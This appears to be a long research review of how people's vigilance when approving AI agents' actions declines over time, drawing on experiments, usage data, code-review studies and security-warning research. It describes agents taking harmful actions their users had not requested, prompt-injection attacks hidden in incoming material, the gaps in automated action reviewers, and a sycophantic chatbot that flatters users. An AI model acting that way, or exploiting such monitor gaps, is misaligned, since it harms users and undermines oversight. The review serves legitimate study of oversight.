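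Even then, the cause would remain uncertain, because the vigilance decrement, habituation and learned trust could each cause a decline after 50 harmless prompts. A break halfway through some sessions, or a new prompt design, would have helped to tell these causes apart.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the product and published the experiment to support its decision to make automated review the default. The vendor recorded the approvals, which gives some protection against biased recording, but the choice of commands or working conditions could still have favoured the classifier. The announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused. The 89% is hard to interpret without those figures, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones and still be useless.

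The testers were not working on their own code, which probably made them less careful. A developer who approves the deletion of her own project may lose a week's work, but a tester loses nothing and so, by the earlier calculation, has little reason to read prompts closely. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch in ordinary work. If a fairer comparison finds the same direction of change over a session, that direction is more likely than the 13.6% to hold there.

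### Trust when most of the advice is wrong

People don't always trust an AI more as they use it. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 participants 40 exam-style questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong but came with explanations supporting them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and took about 45 minutes on average to finish.

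Average trust fell from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end, a small drop given that the adviser was wrong three times out of four. In Fan and colleagues' statistical model, the drop is even smaller, at 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session. Some of it may be due to fatigue rather than the misleading explanations, since tired participants may give lower ratings to anything. The study had no comparison group that saw only correct answers, so we can't tell how much.

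Participants seem to have judged each answer on its own. They trusted correct answers more than wrong ones by 0.37 points, and whether the previous answer had been right made almost no difference to their trust. The paper describes no feedback after each question, so participants, like users of agents, often had no way to know that the AI had just misled them.

Fan and colleagues also report that average trust fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to about 2.0 after ten in a row. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they counted an attack as detected whenever a participant gave it a trust score of 3 or less. A participant who distrusts everything and always answers 2 will produce a long run of "detections" and then answer 2 again. The average after ten in a row comes mostly from such participants, so it would be low even if the earlier questions had no effect on anyone.

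General trust in AI hardly changed. About 10% of participants went from "somewhat trust" before the survey to "neutral" after it, and about 11% moved the other way.

The experiment does add to the evidence that people catch an AI's errors when they can check its answers themselves. On easy questions, participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.7 on average and in correct ones at 5.0. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. When they said they had based their rating on the explanation, they trusted right and wrong answers about equally (4.59 and 4.53). Similarly, alerts in HAT-Lab did little for tasks that were laborious to verify. In both experiments, more suspicion would have been of limited use to someone with no practical way to check whether the AI was right.

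The fall in trust is hard to apply to agents. Participants rated quiz answers and had nothing to lose by trusting a wrong one. People would also soon stop using an agent that misled them in three-quarters of its tasks. The result is consistent with people lowering their trust when they meet many errors, but it doesn't show how they respond to a single attack after hundreds of good results.

### What developers say about their approvals

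Experiments this short can't capture established habits, so surveys are a useful addition. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. It asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading sensitive files, using the internet and running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type.

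Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code weren't reliably more careful when approving the agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who let their agents do more may also run into more trouble, so the association doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. One practitioner interviewed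 for *Let the Agent Do It?* said "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. Still, the survey is a reason to doubt that a course that only describes past attacks will change what people approve.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were a partial exception. They were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It is also possible that people who like to inspect things inspect both code and prompts.

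These answers are all self-reports about a recent month of work, and skipping a close review can be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether the developers were more careful when they started. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people review requests less closely as requests add up during a session, but they leave this for others to test. Anthropic's experiment is the closest to such a test so far.

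### A week with an AI that seemed human

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals spend weeks befriending a victim by text message before asking for money. They asked volunteers to chat with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. They told the volunteers that both partners were people, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

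The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partners with 18%. Volunteers also rated the AI higher on questionnaires about trust and connection, and most sent it well over half of their messages. Some described it as a good listener.

The difference in trust is better supported than the difference in compliance. Only 22 people finished the study, so the compliance percentages represent about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Since every volunteer dealt with both partners, the appropriate test compares each person's two decisions. On that test, the difference would reach the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff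 with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal work, so they may have been less attentive than a committed friend or a practised criminal.

The experiment doesn't show that trust in the AI grew during the week, because Gressel and colleagues measured trust in each partner only once, at the end. A volunteer who liked the AI on the first day would have given the same final score as one who came to like it gradually. Asking a separate group to install the app on the first day would have shown whether the week of conversation mattered. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to lack of time or interest. If people who found the chats dull were more likely to leave, the remaining volunteers were probably more trusting than the original group.

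It also can't show how people's caution towards an AI changes, because the volunteers thought they were talking to a person. An employee who opens a coding agent knows what it is and judges it mainly by its work. The method is the most useful part for a study of agent users. The volunteers had daily contact with the system and then faced a request that tested their actions as well as their feelings.

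### After the session ends

Other experiments on approval are shorter still. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 decisions each, with 20 people for each of four prompt designs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through 18 agent actions in a simulated day that lasted about 15 minutes. It recorded no names or contact details, which protects privacy but makes it hard to test the same people again. Designs like these suit comparisons between prompts that people are seeing for the first time. A prompt may win such a comparison partly because it is new, and that part of its advantage should fade with habituation.

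Suppose that the decline in Anthropic's experiment is real, and that a user who catches 17% of dangerous commands early in a session catches 5% after 50 prompts. She should be back at 17% the next morning if the cause is the vigilance decrement, but start near 5% if she has learned to trust the agent. Habituation would probably put her somewhere in between. Suppose also that she sees 100 prompts a day for 20 working days, and that her rate doesn't fall until the fiftieth prompt. She would catch about 11% of dangerous commands over the month if she recovered fully every night, and about 5% if she never recovered. An experiment that ends on the first day can't distinguish between these outcomes.

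The same gap affects the evidence on training. Suppose that noticing a simulated attack raises someone's detection rate by 20 percentage points. Under the forgetting formula, less than half a point of that gain is left after a month if the stability of the memory is one week, but about 17 points are left if it is six months. HAT-Lab could not have distinguished between these possibilities, even if its participants had been as cautious as they promised, because it stopped before any of them used an agent again.

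Even a second session would help. Researchers could bring testers back the next day and show some of them a dangerous command within the first few prompts, or invite HAT-Lab's participants to do another set of tasks a month later. Li and colleagues stored their data under anonymised Prolific identifiers, so they may have been able to invite participants back. The second session would need different attacks, some tasks without attacks and a comparison group of new participants. Otherwise, people who remembered the first session would expect a trick, and a high score would show only that they had recognised the experiment.

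## Agent users followed over weeks and months

Companies that run AI agents can follow the same accounts for months, which the experiments on approval did not do. Their records show what users click, how often they interrupt the agent and which checks they switch off. The records rarely show whether an action was dangerous, so a fall in checking could mean either complacency or justified trust in a better agent.

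A user can become less vigilant and still be safer if the agent's model improves. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and its user stops a fifth of those, the harmful actions that get through are 0.8% of all its actions. If a better model then halves the rate of harmful actions and the user stops only a tenth of them, that share falls to 0.45%. With the old model, the same loss of vigilance would have raised it to 0.9%.

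Changes in users' vigilance over time are hard to interpret because models improve and people give agents different work as they learn what agents can do. Cautious users may also leave, in which case those who remain were less cautious from the start.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's autonomy study tracked approvals among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from start to stop), compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

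Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than a loss of oversight. A user who approves every action can stop the agent when it asks for approval, so she seldom has to interrupt it. Once she lets it run, interrupting is her main way to stop it. This is a reasonable explanation for why both numbers rise together, but it doesn't show that interrupting catches as much danger as approving each action.

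Users' reasons for interrupting give some cause to doubt that interruptions show vigilance about security. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the largest group, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing a dangerous action wasn't among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. Users who interrupt are clearly paying attention to the work, but so were HAT-Lab's participants when they missed the attacks.

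Part of the rise in interruptions, from 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced ones, may come from counting them per turn. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If new and experienced users differ by that much, interruptions rise per turn but fall per action, from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. The comparison is rough, because the report measures expertise by how well someone knows the task, not how long they have used the agent.

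The users who reach 750 sessions may also be unusual. Anyone who did so between 19 September and the study's publication on 18 February averaged about five sessions a day or more. The share of automatic approval could double without anyone changing their behaviour. For example, one new user in five might always approve automatically while the rest never do. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second reached 750 sessions, the share would rise from 20% to 40%. Anthropic could test this by comparing early and late sessions from the same accounts. It does note that Claude Code starts everyone on manual approval, so some people may just be finding the setting they would have chosen on the first day, rather than becoming less vigilant.

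The study's best evidence that trust in the agent is justified comes from Anthropic's staff. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less makes sense if the agent makes fewer mistakes. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a task can succeed even if the agent did something harmful along the way, such as copying a password to the wrong server.

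The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Better models probably don't explain all of this growth, because it was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic thinks the newcomers may be one reason.

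The mix of work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. According to Anthropic's later report, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. A user may approve actions more freely when drafting a report than when repairing a payment system, without having lowered her standards. But the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%, and mistakes in more valuable work may do more harm, so it is unclear whether the new mix of tasks called for more or less checking.

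### Prompts that users almost always accept

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the automated review described below. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Refusals would have fallen from 7% to 3%, but neither post gives the period or sample behind its figure, so the change may not be real.

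A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous one can still accept 99.9% of prompts, just 0.1 percentage points less than a user who catches none. Someone who accepts 97% could be refusing exactly the 3% that should be refused. The main reason to doubt that users are this careful is the experiment in which Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

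Users reject plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting, much more often than commands, at a rate of 39%. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because a plan is easier to read than a command and people can reject a perfectly safe plan because they would prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that users have not stopped reading altogether. It also fits Anthropic's estimate that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Running a harmful command is usually a decision about how to do something, and users mostly leave those decisions to the agent.

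Many users have also set up their agents to show fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

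The spread of these rules makes the 97% acceptance rate look somewhat worse. Rules remove routine commands from the count, so the remaining prompts should be less routine. They should also come disproportionately from people who chose to keep their prompts, who are presumably more careful. If users judged each prompt on its merits, acceptance should fall as rules spread, unless better models were also proposing fewer bad commands.

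A standing rule also lasts longer than a careless click. A user may write one while working on a harmless hobby project and forget about it when she opens her employer's code. The earlier calculation, in which checking stops being worthwhile after 400 clean actions, predicts that people will want such rules. It also predicts that they will resume checking after they notice a harmful action, but they are less likely to notice one once a rule hides those actions.

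### Automated review replaces most approvals

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users for most approvals. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

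Anthropic describes auto mode as having two checks. The first scans web pages, files and other incoming material for hidden instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The second uses another model to review the agent's riskier actions, with a quick first pass and a slower review of anything flagged. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. Manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing rules.

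The engineering post gives a false-alarm rate, which the announcement of the tester experiment did not. An early version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. But it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

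Anthropic also compared the harm done under each system in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so those in auto mode may have been doing safer work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions. If the monitoring raised more false alarms about auto mode, for example, a smaller share of flagged auto-mode sessions would contain real harm even if auto mode were no safer.

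The case for justified trust is stronger for hidden instructions. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded about 0.09% of the time, even with both manual prompts and automated review switched off. However, the testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. The testers also counted only attacks that would cause irreversible harm, such as theft of data or money, so an attack like the doctored CV would probably not have counted.

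Automated review should weaken two of the causes of declining caution among users who stay on the default. They see fewer prompts, so they have less chance to get used to them, and the prompts they do see are more likely to matter. Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, says that only about 7% of chats in its own automated mode interrupt the user at all. But learned trust may grow faster, because weeks can pass without any visible sign of danger. When the reviewer misses a problem, no prompt appears, and the user has to notice it unaided.

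Outsiders can't yet check most of these companies' figures against the underlying records, though that may slowly change. A pilot described in Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) involved research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Software projects on GitHub provide a public record of how people check agents' work. An agent proposes a change to a project's code in a "pull request", as a human programmer would. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just leave comments.

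*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests from agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, between January and July 2025. The 400 reviewers had each done at least ten reviews, with a median of 17. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose more, from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest stayed the same.

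Reviewers also commented less. Between the first and last tenth, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone looked at the code.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would approve more of its code but inspect it as closely as before. But reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely moved commented about as much as at the start.

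One problem with this argument is that calibrated users also check less when there is less to find.

The second is that reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed, so better code will attract fewer comments however closely they read it. The rise in approvals could account for much of the fall by itself. If approvals never carried comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the observed rise in approvals would reduce the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, which is nearly the whole decline. Some approvals do carry comments, so the true contribution is smaller. Counting comments separately for approvals and other reviews would show how much of the decline the rise in approvals does not explain.

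Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects, to check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' code about ten percentage points more often, and the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%. General leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the gap could come from either complacency about agents or real improvement in agents. The comparison is also between whole groups, because only 26 reviewers had reviewed enough of agents' code in both periods to be compared with themselves.

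The paper's attempt to separate experience from the passage of time is less convincing. If better models were the cause, approvals should depend on the date rather than on how many reviews someone has done. Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each of 343 reviewers and report average coefficients of +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for the date, and they treat the second as negligible. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so a model fitted to about 17 reviews can hardly separate the two effects. Yu and colleagues also don't say whether they put the two variables on a common scale. If the second coefficient is an effect per day, it would cut an approval rate from 37% to 13% over 200 days.

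The pull requests did not become noticeably smaller over the seven months, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier work. But all four main agents received updates in 2025, and the study didn't measure how many defects the agents' code contained. Whether defects among approved changes rose or fell would help distinguish complacency from justified trust.

Comparing reviewers with themselves reduces the problem of cautious people leaving but doesn't remove it, because a reviewer who gave up on agents' code after five bad experiences would not be among the 400.

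### Why the comments themselves did not get worse

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied the same 400 reviewers and found essentially the same rise in approvals, from 30.5% to 36.6% when each reviewer counts equally. Two of the three also worked on the first paper, so this is a further analysis rather than an independent replication.

The researchers then examined whether habituation shows in the language of reviews, perhaps early enough to serve as a warning. They measured four features of 10,104 comments: how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often a comment referred to specific code, and whether it asked a question or requested action. None of these measures declined reliably as reviewers gained experience, even among longer comments.

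The paper offers three reasons for this. Half of the comments had no more than about 11 words, which leaves little text for such measures to analyse. Reviewers also have their own styles, so one may become terser while another becomes wordier, and the changes cancel out. Finally, the change in approvals was small (a standardised effect of 0.25), so any related change in language may have been too small to detect.

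A fourth reason, which seems at least as likely, is that the four measures cover only comments that reviewers wrote. A reviewer who skims half the code will write nothing about that half and her usual kind of comment about the rest. This would fit the first paper, in which comments became fewer, and the second, in which their average length barely changed (17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last).

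The researchers did find a change with sentence embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings are close together. The average distance between a reviewer's earlier and later comments was 0.444, compared with the 0.330 expected if the same comments were in random order. Reviewers changed in different directions, so there was no overall trend.

This is weak evidence of habituation. Comments on the same piece of work tend to resemble one another, so a careful reviewer who moves from one part of a project to another will show the same drift. The drift would also be a poor warning sign. A program that used these distances to tell early comments from late ones scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, slightly above the 0.71 it would have scored by always answering "late".

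Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how often comments mentioned specific code, with little sign of the reverse, so the wording of comments did not give early warning. Neither paper found rising approval of human-written code. The first reports a fall and the second no clear direction. Together, the papers provide good evidence that people approve agents' code more often as they review more of it, but much weaker evidence that carelessness is the cause.

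### What users say about trust and checking

Surveys can cover what usage records leave out, such as whether people feel able to check an answer. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. By the third survey, 74% said they used AI for difficult problems, compared with 57% for simple ones.

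Participants also worked on four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation task. On the hardest, only 47.8% gave the right answer, but the share who believed they had was about 35 percentage points higher. Fewer felt able to prove it. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of working with AI is shifting from finding an answer to verifying it.

This looks like complacency, because people relied on AI most for problems where they had trouble checking it. But the study doesn't show that they checked less as the months passed. It is also very small. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and the number of daily users rose from 11 to 22. Participants joined and left between surveys, so if occasional users lost interest and dropped out, daily use could seem to rise without anyone changing their habits.

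In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues looked more directly at what people do after an AI misleads them. They surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, all of whom reported receiving deceptive answers. "Banal" deception means false or misleading output that nobody intended, such as an outdated fact or an invented reference. After being misled, 54.1% carried on using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

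In interviews with 12 of them, several described becoming more careful. One had started checking answers only after noticing a mistake, and most said they decided whether to check based on the stakes. Trust rose for some people as they discovered what ChatGPT was good for, fell for four who had run into its errors or limits, and stayed about the same for others. People can become both more trusting and more careful if they learn which answers need checking, so greater trust is not necessarily complacency. The interviews can't show whether people had learned this correctly. They took place in early 2024 and relied on people's memories of their earlier attitudes.

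The survey also contains some evidence that cautious users leave. People who said they checked every answer tended to cut back on ChatGPT, while those who checked sometimes tended to keep using it. If agent users behave the same way, the most experienced users in a company's records will include a disproportionate number who never checked much. The survey probably understates how many people quit, because it included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months.

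Some people keep using AI without trusting it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used video diaries and long interviews in homes and offices to study 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots every day. Participants often said that AI had made them more capable, and this seemed to matter more to them than its mistakes. Ten hours before a meeting with investors, one business owner's chatbot failed to deliver the presentation it had promised her. She had to make it herself, but did not consider giving up the chatbot.

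A medical student discovered late in a conversation about investments that the chatbot had invented a key figure, but he did not become more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Another participant said a small chance of error was worth accepting if the consequences were minor.

The study, which Google sponsored, has limits. It recruited keen chatbot users in 2025, so it is unlikely to have included people who had stopped using chatbots because of errors. Participants also mostly asked for text and advice rather than for actions.

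Even so, the medical student's attitude complicates both readings of the usage records, because his reliance was never based on trust. A frightening incident might therefore do little to make a user like him check more. Whether such reliance is complacent depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Accepting the occasional wrong answer about a door fitting is sensible, but the same habit is dangerous when an agent can send out a customer database.

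## What happens to security warnings people see again and again

When people check an AI agent less over the months, it may be because the agent has become safer. Experiments with security warnings can rule out that explanation, because researchers can keep the danger constant. Like an approval prompt, a security warning interrupts a task, describes a risk and asks whether to go ahead.

### Five days of warnings in a brain scanner

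People habituate to warnings quickly. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a study that found a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual areas the second time people saw a warning. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites another study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of this is efficient, since someone who has read a message doesn't need to read it again. Neither result shows whether attention recovers by the next day.

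*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reported two longer experiments in 2018. In one, 15 people each lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day for five days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They looked at 260 images a day, for three seconds each, and rated how serious the warnings among them were. Twenty of the warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another 20 appeared just as often but changed each time, for example by jiggling or gaining a red background. The researchers also included pictures of ordinary software that appeared only once, to separate habituation from tiredness.

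On the first day, people's eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points on a warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen to 7.4. Within a day, it fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, for a total of roughly 0.76 between the first and fourth viewing. It then rose by 0.37 overnight. The break between days therefore restored about half of the attention lost to repetition, and the rest of the loss accumulated from day to day.

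Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline by about a third within a day and about a fifth across days, but it didn't improve recovery overnight. It is unclear whether recovery weakened as the week went on. The scans showed significant recovery on every morning except the last, but no significant downward trend. The paper reports a significant trend in the eye-tracking data, but its test statistic (2.64) normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold.

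### Three weeks of warnings on students' phones

Nobody in the scanner had to decide anything, so the same researchers ran a field trial in which students installed apps on their own Android phones. The students thought they were ranking apps from an independent app store, but the researchers had built it. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three of ten unfamiliar apps. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had used a quiz to confirm that they knew the list.

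Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part on enough days to be included. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, and 37% of these contained a dangerous permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students and changed every time for the other 47, using 16 designs in sets of four.

Both groups refused 87% of the dangerous apps at the start. By the end, students who saw the unchanging warning refused 55%, while those who saw the changing one refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each unchanging warning cut the odds of refusal by about 2.7%, so the odds halved every 26 warnings, compared with every 58 for the changing design.

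Students were also more careful after a day or more without warnings, when their odds of refusing were about 2.2 times as high. That estimate is very uncertain, and any recovery was not enough to stop the decline over the three weeks.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. At the end of the trial, students rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones, so they still recognised the danger when asked. But they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, because no app ever did any harm. Vance and colleagues accept that this "crying wolf" effect may have played a part.

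The comparison between the groups is the study's best argument for habituation. Neither group experienced any harm, so the lack of harm can't by itself explain why the students who saw changing warnings ended 21 percentage points above the others. The changing design wasn't simply more alarming either, since both groups started at 87%. Learned trust could still account for the 11 points lost by the students who saw changing warnings, and for about 11 of the 32 points lost by the others.

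### When routine notifications make people ignore warnings

Psychologists call it generalisation when habituation to one signal carries over to similar ones. This could be a serious problem for security warnings, because software designers deliberately make messages look alike. Someone who dismisses dozens of routine notifications may already be habituated to a warning she has never seen.

*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 people online. Participants sorted images of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each image, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Most participants saw a security warning in place of one of these boxes. Half of them saw it after the first image, before any boxes, and the other half saw it after 14 boxes.

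The warning that looked most like the score box was a website's request for the user's location. About 25% of people accepted it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after 14 score boxes. Acceptance of a similar-looking request to install a browser add-on rose from about 25% to 39%, though this increase was only just significant on a one-sided test. Acceptance did not rise for two messages that looked different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs that can carry malicious code).

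Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they dismissed it no faster after 14 boxes than at the start.

The experiment's evidence that habituation carries over is stronger than its evidence that a different look prevents it. Only about 3% of people accepted the program-saving message at either point, which is too few to rule out a sizeable change. People also responded to that message faster after 14 boxes (p = 0.021), although the paper treats the difference as no change. A later paper, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), strengthens the case with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that habituation carries over less to warnings that look different from notifications or require a different kind of response.

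### Why many people heed browser warnings

People pay more attention to real browser warnings than these experiments might suggest. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues later reported that users clicked through a fifth of Chrome's malware warnings.

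The results were worse for SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that its connection to a website is secure. Firefox users clicked through a third of these warnings, and Chrome users clicked through 70.2%. WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers' view that either users were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones.

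These percentages are calculated per warning rather than per person, so a few users who see many warnings can largely determine them. Suppose nine people each see one warning and heed it, while a tenth person sees 20 and clicks through them all. The click-through rate is then 69%, even though nine users in ten were careful. The percentages also can't show whether anyone became less careful over time.

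Browser warnings likely do better partly because people see them less often. When Google (2025) tested a Chrome setting that warns people before they open an insecure public website, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. At one a week, a user would need more than 16 months to see the 71 or so warnings that each student in the phone trial saw in three weeks.

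False alarms probably matter too. A careless website administrator can trigger an SSL warning as easily as an attacker can, so people who often see these warnings have some reason to discount them. In a 2012 experiment summarised in CybSafe's *Don't work. Can't work?*, all 120 participants noticed a warning about a PDF, but 81.7% downloaded the file anyway. More than half of those who ignored the warning later said they did so because they saw warnings every day.

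A warning's design also affects whether people heed it. After Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to draw attention to the safe choice, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. This is better evidence of design's effect than the gap between Firefox and Chrome, because the two browsers' users may differ in other ways.

Habituation may not be the main reason people ignore modern browser warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed over 6,000 people about real warnings as they encountered them. According to the abstract, reproduced on Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt* page, people's reasons varied with the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. However, habituation is largely unconscious, so people may not be able to report it, which makes a survey better at finding misunderstandings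 than habits.

### Designs that force people to pay attention

Some warnings are harder to ignore because they interrupt the task. CybSafe's *You've been warned* summarises an experiment with 60 people in which 79% heeded a phishing warning that interrupted them, compared with 13% for a passive one. Other designers have tried to prevent automatic clicking by changing the position of the buttons at random. According to Vance and colleagues, a 2007 laboratory study found that people ignored such warnings less often in risky situations.

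A warning design that works when people first see it may not keep working. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

The phone trial is the best evidence that a design's advantage can last. Changing warnings had no advantage at the start but led by 21 points after three weeks. Both kinds of warning became less effective, and the lead grew because the unchanging one did so faster. If the trend in the researchers' model continued, students with changing warnings would also fall to 55% by about the seventh or eighth week.

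### Warnings about AI output

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the chat that said the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement could also harm their relationships and well-being.

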